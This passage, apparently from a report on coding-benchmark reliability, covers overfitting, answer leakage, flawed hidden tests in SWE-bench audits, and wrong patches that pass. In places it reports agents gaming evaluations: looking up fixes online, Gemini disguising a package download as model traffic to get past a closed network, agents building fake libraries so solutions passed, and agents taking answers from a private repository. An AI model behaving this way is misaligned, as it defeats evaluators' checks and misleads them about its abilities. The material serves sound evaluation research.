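Dwork and colleagues also prove a simpler limit, based on the amount of feedback. After *k* yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2ᵏ possible final solutions, so the chance that the final solution has a misleading score is at most 2ᵏ times the limit for a solution chosen in advance. With 4,000 hidden examples, the chance that the score of a solution chosen in advance is off by more than five percentage points is at most 4 in a billion, by a standard formula. After 20 answers, the limit is 0.4%. After 30, it exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

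Coding benchmarks are too small for such guarantees. For 500 tasks, the same formula gives a limit of 16% before anyone has received feedback. The amount of feedback can also be large, since a list of results for each task conveys 500 yes-or-no answers, while the total number of tasks resolved conveys no more information than nine.

### Leaderboards overfit less than feared

These guarantees cover the worst case, and real competitions seem to go much better. Kaggle computes the public ranking from one part of the hidden data and the final (private) ranking from another part, which it uses only once. For *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues compared the two rankings in over a hundred competitions. If participants had fitted their models to the public part, they should have scored lower on the other part. The researchers report "little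 evidence of substantial overfitting". In *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), public and private scores also generally move in parallel, although they diverge widely in some competitions.

Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in the one real competition they examined, which had 1,785 scored submissions from 200 teams. The leading entries did slightly better on the private data than on the public data, and recomputing the results with the Ladder hardly changed the rankings. Blum and Hardt suggest that participants who check only whether a submission clearly beats their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves.

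This reassurance may not extend to coding agents. Kaggle limits how often people can submit, while anyone with enough computing power can run SWE-bench thousands of times. An automatic search that always keeps the highest-scoring version relies on the scores much more heavily than a person would, and training on them goes further still. Kaggle can also detect overfitting by comparing scores on two sets of hidden data, which isn't possible for SWE-bench Verified because it has no second set.

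For now, there is better evidence that models recall or look up answers on coding benchmarks than that developers overfit to repeated scores, and recall and lookup probably distort results more. Opus 4.8 gained about 14 points by searching the web, and a developer would need a lot of feedback to gain that much by trial and error.

### Which remedies help with which leak

| Remedy | Memory from training | Lookup during the run | Repeated scoring |
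|---|---|---|---|
| Removing later project history | no | partly | no |
| Closing the network | no | mostly | no |
| Tasks newer than the model | yes, until the next model | no | temporarily |
| Private tasks from private code | yes, while they stay private | yes, while they stay private | no |
| Limiting submissions | no | no | yes |

Removing the history takes little effort, and an honest agent loses only the fixes it shouldn't see. But in Cursor's audit, agents found the answer on the web about six times as often as in the history, so evaluators who only remove the history leave the more common source of answers available.

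Closing the network is more effective. Dan and colleagues let the agent's container connect only to the model, and in one run this blocked a request for a software package that Gemini had disguised as traffic to the model. With the network closed, however, some agents that couldn't download a library built a fake one in their container, outside the patch. Their solutions passed there but failed when the researchers applied the patches to a fresh copy. Evaluators who close the network should therefore also grade in a clean container, as SWE-bench does.

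Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, with the network closed and many tasks repaired. It couldn't look up the answers on the web, but it may have memorized some in training, since all the fixes are older than the models.

Artificial Analysis's current *Coding Agent Index Methodology* leaves the internet open for Terminal-Bench 4.1, one of the index's component benchmarks, but gives zero to any attempt in which the agent found the solution online. Agents may install packages and read documentation, and they aren't penalized for a search for the solution that finds nothing. This is closer to how developers work, but it relies on a language model to read each record and notice the lookup. Such judges missed many of the cheats in *ImpossibleBench*. They may do better here, because a download is easier to spot than a disguised special case, but closing the network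 would avoid relying on them.

New tasks protect against memorization only if they are newer than the model's training data. A benchmark therefore has to keep adding them, which makes its scores hard to compare over time. In the months after launching its index in May 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, then with FrontierCode, and then with a new version of FrontierCode. New tasks also don't stop a model from looking up a fix that is already public. In February 2026, OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro because it found less contamination there and no model could recite a complete fix. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, mainly because of faulty tests. By then, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

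Benchmark authors can also alter public tests instead of writing new tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) does this for software that must follow a published standard. For the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, it changes account balances and fee limits in the official tests, so an agent that has memorised the original answers will fail. This works only where someone can calculate the new correct answer, so it wouldn't help with a typical GitHub issue.

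Limits on submissions work only if the organiser does the scoring and keeps the tests secret. Once the tests are public, developers can score their agents privately as often as they like and publish only the best result.

Private tasks based on private code are the strongest protection against agents remembering answers or looking them up. Keeping the tasks private isn't enough if the code is public. FrontierCode's tasks are unreleased, but they come from open-source projects whose fixes may be online, so Artificial Analysis still checks every passing attempt for looked-up answers. Private answers can also leak by accident. *SlackBench* (2026) gave agents a GitHub access key that also opened the private repository with the reference answers, and in a few runs agents took the answers from it.

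Keeping tests private also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty ones. Independent engineers could examine SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks because anyone can download them, while users of a private benchmark have to trust its owner, who may also sell an agent. The owner could publish old tasks after replacing them, much as instructors using Marmoset can reveal their tests after the deadline. Outsiders would find the faults late but could still correct the earlier scores.

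## How often do hidden tests reject a correct fix?

A developer who fixes a bug usually writes a test for the fix at the same time. By then, the developer has chosen the names of any new functions and the wording of messages, and may have discussed both with the maintainers. The test can rely on these choices because it only has to check this one change. SWE-bench then uses the test to grade agents that have read the issue but not the discussion. OpenAI gives this as the reason tests from pull requests are often too strict for grading.

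OpenAI looked for such faults in SWE-bench in August 2024, SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026. Each time, it found many tasks on which a correct fix could fail. However, the audits counted flawed tasks rather than rejected fixes, and some correct fixes can still pass a flawed task.

### A name nobody mentioned and two extra bugs

One flawed task comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Its companion program, pyreverse, draws class diagrams. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes about what kind of value a variable holds. For a parameter declared as `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

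The developer who made this change put part of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name. An agent may read the type hints correctly but name its function something else, or extend an existing function. The import then fails, Python can't load the test file, and none of the tests in it run.

SWE-bench's filter for tests that use missing functions should have removed this task, since `get_annotation` didn't exist before the fix. OpenAI doesn't explain how the task passed the filter.

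Another example involves sympy's `nthroot_mod` function, which looks for numbers *x* such that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user noticed that it sometimes misses the answer 0. One such call is `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, where 0 is a solution because 17 × 17 and 0⁵ are both divisible by 17. An agent can fix this by adding 0 to the answers when *a* is divisible by *p*.

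But the original pull request also fixed two other issues with `nthroot_mod`, and its summary lists new support for composite moduli (non-prime values of *p*). The hidden tests cover all three issues, while the task description covers only the missing 0. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The pylint test is overly strict because it rejects code that does everything the user asked for. In the sympy task, the agent's code lacks something the tests check, but nobody told the agent to add it, so the task is underspecified. OpenAI originally called the first fault "narrow" tests, which accept too few of the valid solutions, and the second "wide" tests, which check more than the description covers. In July 2026 it switched to "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts".

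Under the newer names, the fault lies in either the test or the description, but benchmark authors can often repair a task by changing either one. They could make the sympy task fair by describing all three issues or by dropping the tests for two of them. They could repair the pylint task by telling agents the function's name, as SWE-Bench Pro does in its interface descriptions. Reviewers can therefore reasonably disagree about which fault a task has.

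Sometimes the description contradicts the tests. OpenAI gives an example from SWE-Bench Pro, which The Decoder traces to the OpenLibrary project. The agent has to write out entries in a table of contents, and the description specifies the exact spacing. Its examples put one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the description exactly will fail.

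*ImpossibleBench* deliberately created contradictions like this and counted every pass as cheating. The contradiction in SWE-Bench Pro is accidental, and an agent that somehow produces the second space gets full credit.

### How OpenAI screened SWE-bench in 2024

For OpenAI's August 2024 audit, 93 developers who knew Python reviewed 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the 2,294 in SWE-bench. To qualify, each had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had already labelled. The developers didn't necessarily know the projects, but they had time to study the code.

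Three developers separately rated each task on two scales from 0 to 3. One scale measured whether the issue was too vague to be fair, and the other measured whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI treated a 2 or 3 as severe and used the worst of the three ratings, so one developer's severe rating was enough to remove a task.

Under this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an underspecified issue and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other faults. The first two figures add up to 99.4%, which is 31.1 points more than the share removed, so at least 31.1% of the tasks had both of these faults.

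OpenAI acknowledged that its filtering was probably "overzealous" but wanted to be confident in the tasks it kept. If each reviewer wrongly objected to 15% of sound tasks, independently of the others, at least one of three reviewers would object to 39% of sound tasks (1 − 0.85³), while a majority would object to only 6%. Such caution makes sense for building a benchmark, but 68.3% is probably too high as an estimate of how many SWE-bench tasks are unfair. OpenAI published the ratings, so other researchers can recount them under a less strict rule.

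GPT-4o's scores suggest that the reviewers found real problems. With the Agentless system, GPT-4o solved 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench and 33.2% of those in SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks OpenAI selected from those that passed the review. If both scores also hold for the reviewed sample, the 31.7% of tasks that passed contributed about 10.5 of the 16 percentage points (0.317 × 33.2). The other 5.5 points came from the removed tasks, so GPT-4o solved about 8% of them.

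Even if the removed tasks were harder, that can't explain the whole increase in scores. OpenAI compared tasks that should take a developer about the same time, and the average scores of several systems still rose within these groups. But GPT-4o apparently passed about one in twelve of the removed tasks, so not all of them were impossible.

### What three reviewers missed

In February 2026, OpenAI reported on a second review of SWE-bench Verified. It had run its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and picked the 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem the engineers reported.

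They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). According to Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a podcast interview with two OpenAI researchers, 49 of these had overly strict tests and 26 had tests for features that the description never mentioned. That leaves seven with other faults. The audit included both the pylint and sympy tasks.

All 82 had passed the 2024 review, in which any one of three developers could have rejected them. The earlier review therefore probably removed many fair tasks and still missed a lot of unfair ones. Olivia Watkins, one of the interviewed researchers, said it is much easier to find a flaw by comparing the tests with a strong agent's best attempt than by thinking about the task in the abstract. Someone who reads only the human fix may not notice that `get_annotation` was only one of the possible names. The best agents solved 20% of SWE-bench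 in August 2024, so reviewers then had fewer good attempts to compare with the tests.

In June 2025, Brand and Denain judged 14 of the 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks they examined (35%) to be invalid, compared with 59.4% in OpenAI's audit. The 40 came from 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved. Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed.

The two audits selected their tasks differently, which may explain part of the difference in their rates. But Brand and Denain judged tasks strictly because they wanted an upper limit on the share that were flawed. For example, they counted a task as flawed because the issue reported a bug with negative hours and the tests also checked negative minutes, though many developers would expect a good fix to handle both. OpenAI still found a higher rate, perhaps because it had at least six reviewers per task and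 could learn from stronger agents' attempts.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the 30 percent

OpenAI used both AI agents and engineers for its July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro. It first used an automated filter to check the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks, and the filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways.

One review found that 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were broken. Agents built on Codex investigated each task several times. They could read the project's code, run its tests and examine failed attempts, which helped them judge whether an agent being tested could infer a requirement from the surrounding code or could only guess it. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision.

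In the other, five experienced engineers examined each of the 286 tasks. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the gold patch before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI combined the two results into an estimate of about 30%.

In both reviews, some of the broken tasks had tests that check too little, so they can let an incomplete fix pass rather than reject a correct one. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. If each broken task is counted under one main fault, the other broken tasks make up 24.7% of the benchmark in the engineers' review and 23.3% in the agent-assisted one. The results therefore differ mostly in how many tasks have tests that are too lenient, and both indicate that about a quarter of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks can penalise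 a correct fix.

They agreed less on what was wrong with particular tasks. For the types of fault that the agent-assisted review found, the engineers' judgments overlapped in 74% of cases. The engineers were also more likely to find several faults in the same task. But "not broken" was never their most common verdict on a flagged task.

Both reviews covered only tasks that the filter had flagged. OpenAI doesn't report mixing in any tasks that the filter had passed, so the results don't show how often the reviewers would have called a sound task broken or how many broken tasks the filter missed.

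### What the percentages refer to

The highest percentages come from tasks that OpenAI selected because they already looked flawed. The table gives flawed tasks as a share of the tasks reviewed and of the whole benchmark.

| Audit | Tasks reviewed | Flawed among those reviewed | Flawed in the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, August 2024 | 1,699 of 2,294, chosen at random | 68.3% | about 68% |
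| SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | 138 of 500, often failed by o3 | 59.4% | at least 16.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, July 2026, agents and researcher | 286 of 731, flagged by a filter | 69.9% | at least 27.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, July 2026, engineers | the same 286 | 87.1% | at least 34.1% |

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks the audit examined, 82 of which were flawed, and not to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The other 362 are probably better on average, since o3 solved them consistently. Some may still be unfair, because an agent can pass an overly strict test if it happens to make the same choices as the human developer.

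The 2024 figure of 68.3% does come from a random sample, but reviewers applied a harsher rule than in the later audits, so the percentages don't show whether one benchmark is better than another. The fault categories don't match exactly either. In 2024, "underspecified" meant that the issue was unclear. The sympy issue describes its bug clearly, so a 2024 reviewer would have had to object to the tests, but in the 2026 terminology the same task is underspecified.

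### Agents pass many of the flawed tasks

OpenAI wrote that the faults in the 82 tasks made them "extremely difficult or impossible" even for the most capable model or human. Later scores show that many weren't impossible. Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, put the top score on SWE-bench Verified at 93.9% in the Hacker News discussion *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. A model with that score failed about 30 tasks. Even if all of those were among the 82, it passed about 52 of the flawed tasks.

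The same calculation works for SWE-Bench Pro. The best score OpenAI cites is 80.3%, so the model passed 587 of the 731 tasks and failed 144. It must therefore have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks flagged in the agent-assisted review, or at least 105 of the 249 flagged by the engineers. Tests that check too little were the main fault in only about 30 of the 200 tasks, so they can't explain all of these passes. The model must have passed at least 26 of the roughly 170 tasks with other faults.

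An agent can pass a flawed task in several ways:

- It may guess the right name. OpenAI concedes that some models might think of creating a function like `get_annotation`.
- It may do more than the description requires. An agent that noticed the other problems with `nthroot_mod` could fix them all.
- It may remember or look up the human fix, as some agents did on both benchmarks.
- The reviewers may have been wrong, and the task may be fair after all.

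These explanations have very different implications. An agent that extends `nthroot_mod` without being asked has done useful work, though some users might not want the extra changes, while an agent that guesses a function's name has only been lucky. Mia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, told Latent Space that SWE-bench Verified was starting to measure how well agents guess function names.

If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no agent could score above 83.6%. SWE-bench's creators expected a ceiling of 87% to 95%, according to Latent Space, which would put only 25 to 65 tasks out of reach. When the best scores were around 80%, Watkins found the ceiling hard to estimate but thought models might already have reached it without contamination. A model can pass otherwise impossible tasks by remembering their fixes, so the later score of 93.9% doesn't refute her.

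### Who disputes the audits?

OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audited, so it has an interest in which ones people trust. Its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 doesn't look self-serving because, according to Latent Space, even Google's Gemini 3 did better there than OpenAI's GPT-5 models. OpenAI had more to gain from withdrawing that recommendation in July. The Decoder reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro in Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests.

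This doesn't make the findings wrong. Anyone can check, for example, that the description of the pylint task doesn't contain the name `get_annotation`. The overall percentages are less certain because they depend on many judgments about what an agent should be able to infer.

The benchmarks' creators have mostly responded to other points. In the Hacker News discussion, Press said that all benchmarks eventually become saturated, meaning that scores get too close to the maximum to distinguish the best models, and he pointed to newer benchmarks from his team. Another user objected that he hadn't responded to the finding that the tests reject valid solutions.

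As of October 2026, Scale Labs still hadn't responded to the audit on its *SWE-Bench Pro* page. The company says there that people checked the tests for relevance and flakiness (giving different results when nothing has changed). Neither check shows whether the tests would accept a correct fix that differs from the human one. The `get_annotation` test, for example, is relevant to its issue and fails the same way every time. Researchers from Scale did help repair many of the tasks for SWE-Bench Pro V2.

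Epoch AI rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September 2026, but its description of the benchmark still gives the earlier error estimate of 5% to 10%. Estimates for the benchmark range from 5% to a little over 16% of tasks. OpenAI's higher figure comes from the more thorough review, but the many passes on supposedly impossible tasks suggest that its reviewers overstated how serious some faults were.

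### From flawed tasks to rejected fixes

None of the audits measured the false-rejection rate *a*, the share of correct solutions that the tests reject. It depends on how often correct fixes fail on the flawed tasks. Let *f* be the share of tasks that can reject a correct fix, and *g* the chance that a correct fix passes such a task anyway. If the agent is equally likely to write a correct fix for flawed and sound tasks, and sound tasks never reject one, then:

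*a* = *f*(1 − *g*)

For SWE-Bench Pro, *f* is about 0.24, so *a* is 0.12 if half of all correct fixes pass the flawed tasks and 0.18 if only a quarter do. Nobody has measured *g*, and it will differ between agents, since some write code more like the human developers' than others do.

Hidden tests can't have rejected a model's correct fixes on more tasks than the model failed. The top score on SWE-bench Verified is 93.9%, so the tests rejected correct fixes from that model on at most 6.1% of tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, the top score is 80.3%, so the limit is 19.7%. The limit is higher for weaker agents, because they fail more tasks.

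Researchers could measure *a* directly by having engineers judge patches without knowing which had passed, then counting how many of the correct patches the tests had rejected. OpenAI already had 64 attempts by o3 at each of the 138 tasks. Watkins believed the reviewers could look at models' solutions, but OpenAI reported only the number of flawed tasks.

Some correct fixes fail because the tests don't run properly in the evaluator's environment, not because the tests are too strict. Epoch AI excludes 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they don't run reliably on its systems, for example when a test needs network access. At least one run elsewhere had solved 11 of these 16, so most of them are solvable in a working environment. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, so published scores don't always cover the same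 tasks.

Evaluators can prevent other false rejections with a better prompt. Epoch AI tells agents not to modify the tests and explains that it will grade their work with the project's own tests. Without this warning, an agent might rename a function and update the visible tests to match. The hidden tests would still call the function by its old name, so they would reject the work even if it is good.

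### Reporting a second score

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. Its owners would publish the results of any audits, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaned set of tasks.

The second score could change how people interpret the first. Without the 200 tasks flagged in the agent-assisted review, SWE-Bench Pro has 531 tasks. A model that scored 80.3% on the full set failed 144 tasks. If all 144 were flagged, the model solved all 531 remaining tasks. If none were, it solved only 387, or 72.9%. The published score would be the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the model has almost no room to improve on the remaining tasks or fails more than a quarter of them.

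Removing flawed tasks from a benchmark introduces its own bias, especially if reviewers find flaws by looking at failed attempts, because they then examine the hardest tasks most closely. Every fair task they remove by mistake makes the benchmark easier. Strict screening also favours issues with a clear description and one obvious solution. Brand and Denain point out that most engineers' daily work is messier, and that some of the vague issues removed from SWE-bench might have been solvable with more context.

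## How often does a wrong fix pass?

An agent can't fit its code to a hidden test, but the test still catches only the mistakes it checks for. One SWE-bench task, from the Python charting library seaborn, requires a curve-fitting function to handle missing values. In the hidden test, five rows are missing both their x and y values. An IBM agent wrote a patch that removes missing x values and missing y values separately, then raises an error if the two lists have different lengths. The patch passes because the lengths match in the hidden test, but a user whose data is missing only one x value gets the error.

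*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) exposed the mistake with a new test in which only one x value is missing. Judging from the code, the patch would fail in a worse way if one row lacked its x value and another its y value. The lengths would match again, so the patch would fit a curve to wrongly paired points without warning.

### More inputs for short functions

Researchers first tackled weak tests in benchmarks of short functions. EvalPlus, a 2023 project, gave HumanEval about 80 times more tests and added tests to a similar benchmark called MBPP. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model writes some of the inputs and a program varies them, for example by removing or repeating a list item. Rules for each problem filter out invalid inputs, and a reference solution supplies the correct answers. The larger test sets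 caught wrong programs that had passed HumanEval's original tests.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues point out that this method doesn't transfer directly to SWE-bench. New tests for a short function need only new input values, but a test for a large project has to go in the right file and import the right parts of the code.

### Comparing a patch with the gold patch

UTBoost has GPT-4o write such tests. The model gets the issue, the original hidden tests and an outline of the codebase, and picks the three files most likely to need new tests. It then picks functions and lines within those files, and writes the tests and the imports they need.

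UTBoost runs each new test on two copies of the project, one with the gold patch and one with an agent's patch that passed the original tests. If the results differ, it flags the agent's patch as suspicious. Two of the researchers then read the patches and tests and decided whether the original tests had missed an error.

UTBoost found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of them were wrong. Its method compares passing patches with the gold patch, so it couldn't examine the 18% of tasks that no agent had yet solved.

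Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found errors in the parser, the part of the harness that reads the test log. For Django, the parser treated the text before "... ok" on a line as the test's name. But when a Django test has a description, the log shows the name on one line and the description with the result on the next. The parser therefore recorded the description "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test.

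Errors of this kind affected the recorded test lists for 271 of the 500 tasks. Many were probably harmless, since the parser made the same mistake when it read the log for the gold patch. But the parser stores results by name, so two tests with the same description share one entry, and a pass can overwrite a failure. After the researchers repaired the parser and the lists, 79 patches changed from passing to failing.

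With both corrections, 169 patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified no longer did. The leading agent at the time, from Amazon, saw its score fall from 55.0% to 53.6%, and 11 of 45 agents changed rank.

### Writing wrong patches on purpose

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which shares two researchers with UTBoost, applies a more aggressive method to the same 500 tasks. GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the hidden tests, writes further tests, and revises any that seem to require details of the gold patch. The software then traces which lines in the same function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them. GPT-5 writes more tests to run any of these lines that the existing tests don't.

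A test can run a line of code without checking its result, so in the second stage of SWE-ABS, GPT-5 tries to write wrong patches that pass the original tests. Language models vote on whether each patch is wrong or equivalent to the gold patch. If a wrong patch also passes the new tests, GPT-5 adds a test to catch it. If an equivalent patch fails them, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

In a task from astropy, for instance, a file reader must recognise the word "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. GPT-5 wrote a patch that accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No". The patch passed because the original tests used only the first two spellings.

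The researchers then ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 best agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. All of these patches had passed the original tests, but 2,184 (19.8%) failed the strengthened ones. The top agent's score fell 16.6 points, from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. The other agents lost between 10.6 and 18.4 points.

Yu, Cao and colleagues also strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed. On 97 of them (65%), at least one patch that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. By contrast, when OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, it named lenient tests as the main fault in less than 10% of tasks. Reviewers may overlook gaps that only show up when someone tries a wrong patch, though some of the new tests may also be too strict.

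The 19.8% is the share of passing patches that were wrong, assuming the new tests are right. The false-acceptance rate *b*, the share of wrong patches that pass, can be much higher. On the same assumption, the top agent wrote wrong patches for 37.8% of the tasks. The original tests caught 21.2 of those 37.8 percentage points and missed 16.6, so *b* was 16.6/37.8, or 44%.

The same calculation with UTBoost's corrections gives a *b* of 3% for Amazon's agent. The two figures are for different agents, but they probably differ mainly because SWE-ABS searched much harder for errors. UTBoost's figure is best read as a minimum, while SWE-ABS's is too high if its tests reject correct patches.

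### Does a different result prove an error?

Wu and colleagues note that adding tests can only lower scores when a patch has to pass every test. Scores fall whether the new tests catch real errors or reject correct fixes, so a drop of 16.6 points isn't evidence of errors until someone has checked the new tests.

Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the strengthened tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 had tests tied to the gold patch. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display certain values. The gold patch displays them safely and cuts them off at 42 characters, a limit the issue doesn't mention. A new test enforced that limit, so it would have rejected a good fix that used pytest's default limit of 240.

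The researchers corrected these tests before calculating their results. Even without the 53 tasks, the strengthened tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2% of the total. The researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error and found wrong logic in 47 and incomplete fixes in 35. But the classification has no category for correct patches, so it doesn't show how many of the rejections were mistakes.

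The paper's leading example is open to dispute. The issue was a request for Django to pass the database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. Another 25 patches didn't, and failed a new test that used a password stored as a number. The conversion makes the code more robust. But the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, and many developers would consider one a mistake in the user's settings.

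An earlier study, PatchDiff, let reviewers say they couldn't tell whether a patch was correct. It compared 877 passing patches for SWE-bench Verified with the gold patches, and its generated tests found different behaviour in 260. According to Wu and colleagues, reviewers inspected 77 of these and judged 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. A difference from the gold patch is therefore a good reason to inspect a patch more closely, but about two thirds of the inspected patches remained uncertain.

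PatchDiff also ran each project's full set of developer tests, while SWE-bench runs only selected test files. The full set caught 68 wrong patches, including 23 that the generated tests had missed. If the 77 inspected patches are typical of the 260, about 11% of all 877 patches were wrong if the uncertain ones are counted as correct, and about 31% if they are counted as wrong. The 15% to 20% from SWE-ABS is within that range.

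### What maintainers would merge

A patch can do everything the issue asks and still be unwelcome, for instance because it repeats code already in the project. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review patches as they would ordinary contributions. The 296 patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to METR's appendix, 265 of the patches had passed the hidden tests.

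The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged years earlier. METR didn't tell them which patches people had written, and they approved 68% of the human ones. METR treats 68% as the best result anyone could expect from these reviewers and divides the models' approval rates by it, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%.

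After this adjustment, the models' merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their SWE-bench scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that even after the adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass. The two gaps imply that the share of passing patches maintainers would not merge averages about 42% with the adjustment and 60% without it.

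These percentages don't measure how many passing patches were wrong, because maintainers also rejected patches for poor quality. They gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Poor quality includes wordy code and departures from the project's conventions, which hidden tests aren't meant to detect. METR charts the reasons without giving exact shares, but the shares differed between models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the merge rate hardly rose, but many patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

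Small complaints about style don't explain the whole gap either. METR also counted a patch as good enough if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. By that standard, the models' unadjusted results were still 23.8 points below their SWE-bench scores. Serious quality problems can also lower this rating, so the 23.8 points aren't all functional errors.

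The results depend heavily on the reviewer. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, which had only one maintainer in the study. In an older study cited by Wu and colleagues, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118.

Some features of METR's study make the agents look worse than they might in practice. The agents had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the 68% and widened the adjusted gap. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made their reviews more generous to the agents.

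The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the hidden tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch on only one task. METR didn't choose these patches at random, and one case is weak evidence of how often the tests reject a valid patch. But the result suggests that most patches that fail are faulty, even though OpenAI found that at least 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified had tests that could reject a correct fix.

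### Patches that only stop the crash

Security benchmarks often use a much weaker check than SWE-bench. A security bug report may include a proof of concept, which is an input that makes the program crash. Many benchmarks count the bug as fixed once that input no longer causes a crash. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured how much this check misses. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust, along with the tests the maintainers had added when they fixed each bug. The agents didn't see these tests.

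One bug is in PHP's `range` function, which produces a list of values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashes because PHP wrongly treats the empty list as text. A patch can stop the crash by raising an error at that point in the code unless both endpoints are text. But the patch also raises an error for `range(9.9, '0')`, where PHP is supposed to convert the text to a number. The patch passes all of PHP's older tests and fails only the maintainers' new test, which makes this second call and checks the resulting list.

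Le and colleagues ran three Claude models on all 112 bugs.

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the older tests | Passed the maintainers' new tests | Share of crash-stopping patches that failed the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Opus 4.7 nearly solved the benchmark when judged by the crash check alone, but a third of its apparent successes failed the maintainers' tests. The older tests barely distinguished between the models. Like SWE-bench's pass-to-pass tests, they can't show that a patch fixed the bug properly. In *PatchBench* (2026), a University of Maryland benchmark for C and C++ bugs, checking only for the crash similarly inflated the solve rates of 11 agents by an average factor of 1.83.

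Showing agents the proof of concept mostly improved their results on that one check. For the 62 Go bugs, the proof of concept was a short, readable program. When Sonnet 4.0 could see it, the share of crashes it stopped rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share of patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. The gap between the two scores grew from 27.5 to 46.8 points, much like the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests.

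Some of the patches that failed the maintainers' tests may still have been acceptable. Le and colleagues confirmed that each project's own fix passes its tests, but not that other correct fixes would. In *CodeMechanic* (2026), researchers read 51 patches that had stopped the reported crash, all from their own repair tool. They judged 34 acceptable, but only 17 of those behaved like the developer's repair. A test that required the developer's exact behaviour could have rejected the other 17.

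## How can a task say what is required without showing the tests?

When hidden tests depend on decisions the agent wasn't told about, the task writer can add those decisions to the task description. But every added detail takes a decision away from the agent, and a wrong detail can mislead it.

### The three parts of a SWE-Bench Pro task

SWE-Bench Pro builds its tasks from commits, which are saved sets of changes to a project. The commits' descriptions are often incomplete or missing. Scale Labs cites a commit whose only text is "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". A human writer expanded this into a full bug report, explaining that the app rejects contact files in the newer format, listing the steps that reproduce the failure, and stating that the app should import the usual fields and ignore any it doesn't recognise.

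SWE-Bench Pro calls this text the problem statement and adds requirements and, for some tasks, an interface.

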